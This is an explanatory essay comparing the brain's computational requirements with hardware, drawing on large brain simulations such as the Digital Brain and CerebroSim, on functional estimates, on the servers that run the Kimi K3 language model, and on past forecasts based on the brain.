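The simulation software divides time into steps of one millisecond or a tenth of a millisecond. In each step, every processor updates its own neurons, sends their spikes to the other processors, and applies the spikes it receives to the synapses. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes this cycle for the Digital Brain, a human-scale model developed at Fudan University in Shanghai.

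The Digital Brain uses a common form of the integrate-and-fire model, in which the main quantity to update is the neuron's voltage, V. It changes according to the equation

C dV/dt = −g(V − V₀) + I

where C is the cell's capacity to store charge, g is the rate at which charge leaks out, V₀ is the voltage at which the leak stops, and I is the current from synapses and background noise. In a step of length Δt, the program adds Δt/C times the right-hand side to V. Suppose that C/g is 20 milliseconds and that a neuron with no input is 10 millivolts above V₀. A one-millisecond step then lowers its voltage by 10/20, or half a millivolt. If the input instead pushes V up to a threshold, the program records a spike, resets the voltage and holds it there for a short time.

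When the neurons of the Digital Brain fire 7 times a second on average, they produce about 600 million spikes in each millisecond of brain time. Each spike has to reach hundreds of synapses, many of them on other GPUs. A separate message for every synapse would overwhelm the network, so each GPU lists the ID numbers of its spiking neurons in one message per destination GPU. The receiving GPU looks up those numbers in its table of connections and adds the strength of each active synapse to a running total for the receiving neuron. The total fades over the following milliseconds, as the current at a real synapse does, and feeds into I at the next step.

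No GPU can start the next step until all of them have finished the current one, so the slowest GPU determines how long each step takes. To shorten the wait, each GPU computes the effects of its own neurons' spikes while spikes from other GPUs are still arriving. Lu and colleagues also put neurons that communicate a lot on the same GPU, which cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to about half.

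Most of the running time goes on moving data. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports how much of the hardware's arithmetic speed an earlier version of the program used. Each GPU could in theory do 9 trillion FLOP/s, but it reached about 150 billion in the fastest stage and only 2 to 3 billion, roughly 0.03% of the maximum, when adding up the spikes that had arrived. A GPU reads numbers quickly when they are side by side in memory, but the synapses that fire in any one step are scattered.

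Sending spikes between computers also uses the network inefficiently, because the messages are small. In CerebroSim, a human-scale simulation from September 2026, the average message holds 357 bytes, but a network link reaches full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *CerebroSim* that such messages would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity. Their program collects messages that are going the same way and forwards them together. It also models the time a real spike takes to travel down an axon, which averages 76 steps, so it can usually hold a spike back and still deliver it on time. With these methods, the whole program ran 59% to 262% faster than with standard communication software.

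### The runs so far

The usual measure of a simulation's speed is its slowdown, the number of seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity. A slowdown of 1 means the simulation runs as fast as a living brain.

A small cluster can simulate a network the size of a human brain, but only very slowly. In October 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished simulating one second of activity in a network of 100 billion neurons and almost 1,000 trillion synapses. According to *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, this took 50 days on 27 ordinary processors, which is about 4.3 million times slower than real time. The cluster could not have had enough memory to store that many synapses, so the program must have run without a full record of them.

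In 2012 IBM simulated 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on the American supercomputer Sequoia. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time. Modha (2012) states in the post *1014* (meaning 10¹⁴) that this was not a realistic brain. The neurons were those of TrueNorth, a low-power chip that IBM was designing, and the engineers had simplified them to suit the hardware.

The Sequoia run is also a test of the traversed-edges method, because AI Impacts used the same machine's score in its comparison with the brain. A smaller run of IBM's software averaged 8.1 spikes per neuron per second. At that rate, the large network would have had to deliver about 10¹⁵ spikes per second of brain time, and Sequoia's score of 2.3 × 10¹³ traversed edges per second would imply a slowdown of about 50. The actual slowdown was about 30 times greater. Either delivering a spike takes much more work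 than following a link in the benchmark, or updating half a trillion neurons took most of the time.

In 2013 a Japanese and German team simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on the K computer in Kobe (RIKEN, *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer*, 2013). Simulating one second of the network's activity took 40 minutes. The team connected the neurons at random. It aimed to test the software and the machine, and did not expect to learn anything about the brain.

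The Digital Brain was much larger and faster, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran 65 times slower than real time on 14,012 GPUs. Two other recent simulations model parts of animal brains more faithfully. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated a patch of cortex from each of 32 visual areas in the macaque, with natural densities of neurons and synapses. A team from Japan and the United States simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, dividing each neuron into hundreds of compartments (GeekWire, 2025).

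| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Slowdown | Detail of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 4.3 million | Spiking neurons with realistic firing patterns |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Sequoia, 1.6 million processor cores | 1,542 | Neurons of a planned chip |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 2,400 | Random wiring |
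| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 | Simple neurons, wiring probabilities from brain scans |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 | Simple neurons, natural density |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | up to 32 | Hundreds of compartments per neuron |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | not known | Simple neurons, wiring probabilities from brain scans |

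The Digital Brain simulated about 170 times as much synapse activity per second of computing as the K computer run, by the simple measure of synapses divided by slowdown. Some of the gain came from using a simpler simulation. The Digital Brain took one-millisecond steps, ten times longer than the K computer run's, and its synapses were fixed. The K computer team gave each synapse between excitatory neurons (those that make others more likely to fire) 24 bytes of memory, partly so that it could change during the run.

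The range of slowdowns for the Digital Brain reflects how often its neurons fired. At average rates of 7, 15 and 30 spikes per second, simulating one second of activity took 65, 78.8 and 118.8 seconds. Firing four times as often less than doubled the time, which suggests that around 50 of the 65 seconds did not depend on the number of spikes. The lower rates that Carlsmith considers realistic would therefore not have made the run much faster. The Digital Brain is far less efficient than the program assumed in Carlsmith's estimate, which computes almost nothing while synapses are idle.

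Simulating 86 billion neurons is also less demanding than the number suggests, because four in five are in the cerebellum, where the Digital Brain gives each neuron only 100 incoming synapses, compared with 1,000 in the cortex. At these averages, the whole model would have about 24 trillion connections, half the published total. Counting each connection twice, once for each of two types of receptor, would explain the difference.

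Researchers simulated a human-scale cerebellum of 68 billion neurons on the K computer, a much older machine. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time according to an abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, or 416 times slower according to Lu and colleagues.

### The run planned for JUPITER

Researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany plan to use the centre's JUPITER supercomputer to simulate a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They were still preparing in March 2026, and there is no confirmed report that the full run has taken place.

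The figures for JUPITER are a projection. Golosio and colleagues ran their software on up to 1,024 GPUs of another machine, Leonardo in Italy. Each GPU held 225,000 neurons and 2.5 billion synapses, for a total of 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, about a fortieth of the synapses planned for JUPITER. Leonardo's operators did not allow larger runs, so the team made estimates for larger networks by having four GPUs each build only their own share of one. The team could use this method to test whether the network fits in memory and how long it takes to build, but not how fast it would run, because the missing parts exchange no spikes.

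A climate model described in NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* (2026) used 20,480 of JUPITER's chips. If the cortex model used the same number, each chip would have to hold 4.9 billion synapses, nearly twice as many as each GPU held on Leonardo.

### The cost of more detailed neurons

The macaque and mouse models have about the same number of synapses, 24 billion and 26 billion, and the mouse model has roughly twice as many neurons. The macaque model ran 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs, while the mouse model used over 90% of Fugaku and ran up to 32 times slower than real time. The main reason is that the mouse model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments, while the macaque model uses a single voltage for the whole cell.

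The mouse run shows roughly how much computation this detail takes per neuron. Feng and colleagues quote an estimated performance of 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Simulating one second of brain time took 32 seconds, and therefore 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for each of the 9 million neurons. That is about 26,000 times Carlsmith's highest figure per neuron, and close to the figure from Beniaguev and colleagues.

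At the same computing power per neuron, simulating 86 billion neurons at the speed of a living brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The per-neuron figure is probably too high for the cerebellum, whose many tiny cells have few branches, and may be too low for the large cells of the human cortex. The total is about a fifth of the 10²² FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gives for this level of detail.

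Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation that supplied the data on cell types and connections, told GeekWire that a whole macaque brain of 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku. Whether a model fits depends on the computer's memory. If each neuron took as much computing time as in the mouse run, the macaque model would run about 20,000 times slower than real time, so simulating one minute of brain activity would take about two weeks.

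### CerebroSim on LineShine

CerebroSim, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, is the largest simulation so far that builds a human brain's structure from scans. A team at Sun Yat-sen University in China ran it on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that ranked first in the world in June 2026. The simulation used 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes, each a separate computer with 608 processor cores.

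LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, so the simulation's share was about 34 megawatts, or 1.7 million times the brain's 20 watts. If the simulation ran slower than a brain, the difference in energy would be even larger, because the simulation would have drawn that power for longer to produce the same activity.

The simulation sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 1% of the 2.2 × 10¹⁸ its nodes could in theory do. The low figure is due to the kind of work. On the benchmark used to rank supercomputers, which is mostly arithmetic on large, full tables of numbers, LineShine reached 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s according to ITPro (2026), about 80% of the whole machine's theoretical maximum.

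Memory set the minimum size of the machine. Feng and colleagues found that the whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes, and they used four times as many to make it run faster. Each node has 576 gigabytes of memory, so 4,608 nodes have 2.65 million gigabytes, or 27 bytes per synapse. The synapses themselves took up less than that, because the neurons and the spikes in transit also need memory. Fiala's scheme for a full map of the brain's connections uses 16 bytes per synapse, and Cannell estimates less than one byte per synapse for the connection strengths alone. A machine with 4,608 nodes would have drawn about 9 megawatts.

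The team also developed a method that avoids storing synapses. The wiring is random, and a computer produces "random" numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting number. Whenever a neuron fires, the program can reuse the same starting number to regenerate the neuron's list of targets, strengths and delays. In a test on 144 nodes, with a model of about 0.8% of the brain's regions, a more compact index reduced memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses as well reduced it to 21.8%.

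Regeneration works only for synapses that don't change with experience, because once a synapse changes, its strength no longer follows from the formula and the program has to store it. A randomly wired network can be reduced to a formula and a few statistics because it has learned nothing. The method therefore does not settle the dispute between Byrnes and Cannell over how compactly a computer could store a brain's synapses.

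The slowdown of CerebroSim is unknown because Feng and colleagues give the computing time for the main part of the run, 2,867 to 2,930 seconds, but not the amount of brain time simulated. The slowdown would be about 2,900 if the run simulated one second of brain time and about 29 if it simulated 100 seconds. Without the simulated time, nobody can tell whether CerebroSim is faster than the Digital Brain or how much larger a machine it would need to run at brain speed.

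### What the models leave out

The scans behind the human-scale models are far too coarse to show individual connections. The Digital Brain team scanned the head of one of its own members and divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across. A cube of cortex corresponds to about 830,000 neurons in the model. The scans show roughly how strongly any two cubes are connected, but not which way signals travel, and the program then draws the individual connections at random. If memories and skills depend on which synapses are strong, as neuroscientists think, a model built this way contains none of the scanned person's memories or skills.

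The two largest scan-based models cannot form memories because their synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left learning out of CerebroSim because, they said, biologists do not yet know enough to set the parameters for learning across a whole brain. The Digital Brain also omits the delays between neurons and many types of receptor, and its cortical neurons have 1,000 incoming synapses, while real ones may have up to 10,000. The far more detailed mouse model has no learning either. Arkhipov said it also lacks realistic sensory input and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions.

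The best evidence that a human-scale model does something brain-like comes from the Digital Brain. Lu and colleagues compared the model's signals with those from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. For a person at rest, the average correlation was 0.93. The team had adjusted the model's synapses region by region to follow those same fMRI signals, which makes the high correlation less impressive.

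The researchers also tested the model on a task in which the volunteer looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was, from 0 to 10. They worked out from his scans what input his visual cortex must have been receiving, fed that input, rather than the pictures, into the matching part of the model, and let the activity spread. The model's activity had a correlation of about 0.98 with the real scans in the region that received the input, but the average across the brain was 0.53. A separate statistical formula, fitted to the volunteer's real brain activity, then turned the model's activity into predicted ratings, which had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings.

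This shows that activity spread through the model somewhat as it does through the brain, but not that the model judged the pictures, because both the input and the formula that read out the answers came from a brain that was looking at them.

The match also didn't require 86 billion neurons. Lu and colleagues fitted the synapses in a model of 200 million neurons, with 100 synapses each, and transferred the resulting statistics to the full-sized model. They report that the two sizes produce highly consistent fMRI signals. An fMRI signal averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a network 430 times smaller can reproduce it about as well. A good match is therefore weak evidence that a model's neurons behave like the individual neurons of a brain.

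CerebroSim's published results are patterns of spikes. Feng and colleagues show 5,638 neurons from a region that handles touch firing steadily in a normal state and more irregularly in a state meant to resemble epilepsy. Such results could be useful for studying disease, but they don't test thinking, and no human-scale run is known to have produced it.

### Whether a simulation sets a ceiling

Simulating how the brain does its work usually takes much more computation than just doing the work, which is all an AI has to do. This is a reason to treat the hardware used for these simulations as an upper limit on what a human-speed AI needs.

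Byrnes illustrates this with an emulator, a program that lets a modern PC play games written for an old console. An emulator normally reads each instruction in the game and does what the console would have done, without simulating the console's transistors. Suppose the console's processor has 4,000 transistors and takes three clock ticks per instruction. A program that updates every transistor at every tick does 12,000 updates per instruction, while an emulator might need a few dozen operations. Rewriting the game for the PC could avoid most of those operations too. Brain simulations resemble the transistor-by-transistor program because they compute the voltage of every neuron at every step, whether or not it affects what the brain does.

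The analogy is limited because people who write emulators know what each instruction is supposed to do. Nobody has a similar list of what the brain's operations do, and Jonas and Kording's experiment with the 6502 chip suggests that compiling one by observation would be hard. But AI developers don't need the list if they can train a system to do the same tasks in a different way.

A more serious objection is that a simulation gives a ceiling on the hardware needed only if it works. If the console's transistors were connected at random, in roughly the right proportions for each part of the chip, a simulation of it would have the correct number of transistors and switch them at a plausible rate, but it would not play any games. The size of the computer running it would therefore not show how much hardware a game requires. CerebroSim and the Digital Brain have much the same problem.

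The hardware needed depends heavily on what would turn these simulations into working brains. One possibility is that simple neurons are good enough and the models lack only the right connections and strengths. Correcting those would hardly change the amount of arithmetic, since the program would still update the same number of neurons and deliver a similar number of spikes. It would need enough memory to store every synapse, but the 4,608-node minimum suggests that a machine like LineShine has more than enough. In that case, the hardware used in the present runs would be an upper limit on what a slow-thinking AI needs. An upper limit for an AI at brain speed would also require removing the slowdown, which was at least 65-fold for the Digital Brain.

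The other possibility is that thinking depends on mechanisms the models omit. Simulating neurons in as much detail as the mouse model does would take about 90,000 times the arithmetic speed that CerebroSim sustained. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the Digital Brain, expect that simulating learning, detailed dendrites and synapses that behave partly at random could require far more computation than present supercomputers can provide. They describe their figures as speculation, but they believe the biggest machines are already roughly large enough to model every synapse in a simple way, so the computation needed for further progress depends mainly on the brain's complexity.

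Learning takes place over seconds to months, so Wang and Aimone would ideally like simulations that run much faster than a living brain. The Digital Brain ran 65 times slower than real time. At that speed, a model that had to learn for 20 years, as a person does before adulthood, would need 1,300 years of computing.

The supercomputer runs can't show which of these two possibilities is right, because every human-scale model lacks both the right wiring and the extra mechanisms. The evidence on whether simple neurons are enough still comes from small circuits, such as those in the retina and the one that controls the crab's stomach, and it moderately favours the view that they are. If Carlsmith is right that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain, LineShine's arithmetic speed is more than 2,000 times what is needed. But that conclusion comes from counting the brain's parts, and CerebroSim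 adds little support for it.

The runs are better evidence of how much more hardware a working machine needs than a calculation on paper suggests. CerebroSim used about 1% of its nodes' arithmetic capacity and the mouse simulation about 2%, though different teams ran them on different processors. At the same efficiency, a program that imitated spikes and needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of useful arithmetic would need a computer with a theoretical speed of about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. An AI that did not imitate spikes could avoid much of this waste by using calculations that suit the chips better.

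The Allen Institute suggested in May 2026 that a true emulation of a human brain would need hardware on the order of an entire data centre. It expects such an emulation to be a few decades away. More computing power alone would not be enough, since scientists would still have to infer what many neurons do from their connections and the chemicals they release.

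## What AI systems in use show

AI systems in use recognise pictures, write programs and answer questions, as people do, although they copy almost none of the brain's parts. Researchers can therefore compare their hardware with the brain task by task, without knowing which details of a neuron matter. Brain simulations do copy the brain's parts, but no human-scale run is known to have produced any thinking.

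### Scaling up from one part of the brain

The oldest way to make this comparison is to find a machine that can do the job of one part of the brain, work out how much computation the machine needs, and multiply by how many times larger the whole brain is than that part. Carlsmith's study for Open Philanthropy calls this the functional method.

Moravec based his estimate for the whole brain on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. It sends the results to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that the retina's job was to detect edges and movement, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying the retina's figure by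 these ratios gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate movement, signal that something expected has not appeared, and adapt to different levels of light. Carlsmith also considered artificial neural networks that predict the signals of the retina's output cells. Covering all million cells this way might take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The same scaling gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers, partly because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

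The visual cortex, which processes the signals from the eyes, offers another starting point. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, and uses about 10⁹ operations per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The estimate for the whole brain is then

brain FLOP/s = 10¹⁰ × k / f

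where f is the fraction of the brain's capacity that does this job, and k is how many times more computation the network would need to be fully as good as a person. The network probably needs some increase, because small changes to a picture can fool it and people know more than 1,000 kinds of object.

| Estimate | Fraction of the brain doing the job (f) | Extra computation needed (k) | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
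|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith calls the values behind f and k "very made-up". The visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, so nobody knows how much of it is used to recognise objects at any moment.

Scaling is the weak step in all these estimates, because it assumes that every part of the brain does the same amount of computation for its size. The result also depends heavily on how size is measured, as the cerebellum's share of the brain's computation is 80% when scaling by neurons but only 10% when scaling by volume. The retina is an especially doubtful sample, since it is more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience. Carlsmith takes the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that the range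 of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s obtained by counting the brain's parts is not much too low. He gives even less weight to the retina networks, which suggest that the range might be too low.

### A large language model on one server

Language models do whole tasks that people do, so comparing them with people requires no scaling up from a small part of the brain. The leading American companies do not publish the size of their models, but Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, does. In July 2026 it released the parameters of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download. Moonshot's technical summary, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. The largest Chinese models before it had 1.6 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. In November, Moonshot released the parameters of a successor, K3.1 Pro (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*,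 2026). The successor is the same size (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026), so a calculation for K3 largely applies to it too.

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and averages about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the computer multiplies numbers that represent the text so far by the model's parameters and adds up the results, so each parameter used takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, under 4% of its total. Most of its parameters belong to groups called experts, and for each token the model selects 16 of the 896 experts in a layer.

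All 2.8 trillion parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may use different experts. At 4 bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. According to a user's post on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the actual size is 1.56 terabytes because some parameters are in a 16-bit format.

The smallest standard NVIDIA machine that can hold K3 is the DGX B300, a server with eight Blackwell Ultra chips of 288 gigabytes each, or 2.3 terabytes in all. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, calls the fit tight. The previous generation of chips has less memory, so K3 needs 16 of those. By NVIDIA's specifications, the DGX B300 uses 14.5 kilowatts, weighs 168 kilograms and measures about 44 by 48 by 90 centimetres, or 193 litres. It uses about 725 times as much power as a brain, weighs 120 times as much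 and takes up 160 times the space.

Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of NVIDIA hardware, tested K3 on one of these servers. A single user got 101 tokens per second. The arithmetic for this single stream of text is

2 × 104 billion × 101 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

This leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text, which is small for the short texts in the test. The result is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, and about a fiftieth of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s he thinks is probably enough. An RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, has four times the necessary arithmetic speed, but holding K3's parameters would take 65 of those cards.

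In theory, the server can do 7.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, so a single stream uses about 0.03% of its capacity. Its use is this low mainly because the chips must read every active parameter from memory for each new token. The 104 billion active parameters take up 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each and 208 gigabytes at 16 bits. K3 mixes these formats, so the actual size is in between. NVIDIA (2025) gives the server's memory bandwidth as 64 terabytes per second, which allows a single stream at most 300 to 1,200 tokens per second.

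The measured speed is lower still. Each token passes through 93 layers in order, and the chips have to exchange partial results as it does. At about 9.5 milliseconds per token, each layer takes a tenth of a millisecond, so small delays add up. vLLM's programmers cut the total delay by 6% by shortening a preparation step from 0.87 to 0.034 milliseconds.

A technique called speculative decoding produces more text from each pass through the model. A small, fast model predicts the next seven tokens, and K3 checks all seven in one pass. Each pass then yields about 4.7 tokens for computer code and 2.6 for creative writing, which is harder to predict. On 16 chips, vLLM measured an increase from 118 to 370 tokens per second. LMSYS (2026), which develops a competing program, reports similar speeds of about 113 without the technique and 423 with it. Openzeka's gain on the eight-chip server was smaller,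 from 101 to 188. At 370 tokens per second, the useful arithmetic comes to 7.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, still in the lowest part of Carlsmith's range.

### The minimum machine and each user's share

The hardware needed per AI is much greater when a machine serves one user than when it serves many. Running even one copy of K3 takes a machine that can hold the whole model in memory. The same machine can serve many users at once, because they all use the same parameters and only their text differs.

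When 64 people used Openzeka's server at the same time, each got 27.5 tokens per second. The total was 1,759, about 17 times the output for one user. Sharing raises total output because the chips can read an expert's parameters once and apply them to every token routed to that expert. If tokens were routed at random, about 32% of the experts, or (1 − 16/896)⁶⁴, would be unused by all 64 tokens, so the chips would have to read the other 68% in each pass. Each pass would read roughly 5 to 20 times as much data as for one user but produce 64 times as many tokens.

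Each user's text counts as one instance in the table.

| Quantity | Whole server, one user | One of 64 users' share | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 | 1/8 | – |
| Power | 14.5 kilowatts | 227 watts | 20 watts |
| Mass | 168 kg | 2.6 kg | 1.4 kg |
| Volume | 193 litres | 3 litres | 1.2 litres |
| Tokens per second | 101 | 27.5 | about 3 when speaking |
| Arithmetic used, FLOP/s | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 5.7 × 10¹² | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ (estimate) |

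The power figures are the server's rated power and exclude cooling and other data-centre overheads. The shares of a chip are averages, and K3 could not run on an eighth of a chip alone.

The number of users who can share the server depends on how much text the model must hold in memory for each of them. After loading K3, the server has about 0.74 terabytes of memory left for this, or 12 gigabytes for each of 64 users. Openzeka's test used only 128 tokens of input and 128 of output. K3 can handle a million tokens at once, and users with very long texts would take up much more memory, so fewer could share the server. The designers reduced this memory use by giving 69 of the 93 layers a record that stays the same size as the text grows.

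Speculative decoding speeds up output for a single user but slows it down when the server is busy. With 64 users, it cut each user's speed from 27.5 to 11.2 tokens per second, because the chips spent time checking guesses that K3 then rejected. An operator therefore has to choose between running the fastest possible AI and running the largest number of AIs.

K3 follows the pattern Cannell described for brain-sized networks. It needs at least eight chips to run, but when 64 instances share a server, each uses the equivalent of an eighth of a chip. The minimum helps determine whether a single AI could run on a small, easily hidden machine, but estimates of how many AIs the world's chips could run depend on the share per instance. At Openzeka's speeds, a thousand of these servers could run 64,000 instances, whereas counting one server per AI would give only 1,000.

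### How the speeds compare

People speak at about 150 words a minute and read silently at around 240. At three quarters of a word per token, K3 produces text far faster than people speak or read.

| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Person speaking | 150 | 3.3 |
| Person reading silently | 240 | 5.3 |
| Upper limit for reading in Openzeka's test | 700 | about 15 |
| K3, 64 users on one server | 1,240 each | 27.5 each |
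| K3, one user on one server | 4,500 | 101 |
| K3, one user on 16 chips with speculative decoding | 16,700 | 370 |

In Openzeka's test, a reply of 128 tokens, or about 96 words, took 1.27 seconds from start to finish. A person takes about 38 seconds to speak that many words.

If the server produced the same total number of tokens but served more users at a slower rate, it could generate text at speaking pace for about 530 people. Each person would use 27 watts, close to the brain's 20, and 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, less than a tenth of Carlsmith's lowest figure. Both numbers understate the hardware needed to reply at human speed, because language models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and a user who has to wait for all of them gets a reply much more slowly than the token rate suggests.

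In 2024, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second, however fast the senses take information in. A skilled typist, for example, presses about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of new information. By the same measure, K3's output of 101 tokens per second carries roughly 400 bits per second.

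The figure of 10 bits per second also fits Byrnes's view that people permanently store at most 100 bits per second. At 10 bits per second, his total of 10 gigabytes would fall to 1 gigabyte, although people may remember things at a different rate than they act.

Zheng and Meister's estimate covers only the choices expressed in deliberate behaviour, which makes it a poor measure of thinking. It leaves out the constant small corrections that keep a person upright, and any thought that leads to no action. A chess player who picks one of 32 possible moves has produced 5 bits, whether the choice took a second or ten minutes. A brain that produces 10 bits per second may therefore do an enormous amount of computation for each bit, so the estimate is not evidence that a slow computer could match the brain.

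A fairer comparison gives people and AI the same tasks and the same time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven research problems in machine learning. With two hours for each problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but gained less from extra time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the point at which people overtake them has probably moved. The results show that a system can be faster than a person at every step and still take longer to reach a good answer, or never reach it.

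METR is better known for measuring AI "time horizons", which show how difficult a task a model can manage, not how fast it works. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a time horizon of eight hours might take ten minutes or two days to do a task that takes skilled people eight hours.

### Uneven abilities

K3's server is enough hardware for any task that K3 does as well as a person. For tasks it does badly, we can't tell from the server's size how much hardware is needed, because better software might be enough or the model might need to be many times larger. Most jobs combine both kinds of task. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten described AI programming assistants as excellent at writing an emulator for an old games console, since the internet is full of examples, but hopeless with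 a company's decades-old code that nobody outside the company had seen.

Another reader argued that AI will never be "roughly equal" to people, because existing systems are already much better than people at some things and much worse at others. On this view, by the time AI can do everything a person can, it will probably be far better than any person at most of it, and it may use far more hardware than human-level ability requires. There may therefore never be a machine whose hardware shows how much human-level AI needs.

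Some of K3's size could already be surplus in this sense, since a language model stores facts on more subjects than any person could learn. K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, which is 16 to 156 times what Byrnes thinks a person's knowledge requires, but only a fortieth of Cannell's 62.5 terabytes for a brain's synapses. But K3's parameters do not change while it runs, and an AI that kept learning, as a person does when working on a problem for a month, might need more hardware.

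An AI can also become more useful without needing more hardware. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3 and uses the same number per token, but Moonshot trained it much more on practical tasks and changed some of the layers that draw on earlier text. 问舟 compares the two models on Agent Arena, which ranks AI agents by their performance in real users' sessions. K3 was 0.9% better than the average model and K3.1 Pro was 5.1% better. K3.1 Pro ranked thirteenth, the highest of any open-weight model. The twelve models above it were closed, so nobody outside the companies that made them can do this calculation for the best AI now in use.

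### The record of forecasts based on the brain

Forecasters have used brain estimates to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and enough time has passed to check some of the predictions.

In the late 1990s Moravec multiplied the figure for the retina by about 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. By 2020 a $10,000 graphics processor could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, came close a few years later. Neither made a PC as capable as a person. Moravec's hardware forecast was good, but K3 suggests that he looked at the wrong quantity, because a gaming card is fast enough for K3's arithmetic but doesn't have enough memory to hold it.

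Kurzweil was too optimistic about hardware. In 2005 he estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. At the price of the $10,000 processor, $1,000 bought 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2020, a thousandth of what he expected, though gaming cards gave several times more for the money. His best-known prediction, that a computer will pass for a human in conversation by 2029, depends less on this price. Both forecasters recognised that hardware alone was not enough and gave separate arguments about software.

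Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made the most detailed forecast of this kind in 2020, in a report known as *Biological Anchors*. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a human-level AI, mostly by starting from Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. For a model that does as much computing per second as a brain, the total depends on how many attempts it needs during training and how many seconds of work each attempt takes before the model can learn from the result. Cotra repeated the calculation for tasks that last seconds, weeks or years, added other starting points, such as all the computing done by animal brains during evolution, and took a weighted average. Her median estimate for when someone could afford that much computation was in the 2050s.

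That now looks about twenty years too late, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. The main error was in the growth of "effective compute", the computation available for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, with software becoming only 1.3 times as efficient each year. The research group Epoch AI put the actual growth at 10.7-fold a year, from 3.6 times as much computation and software 3 times as efficient.

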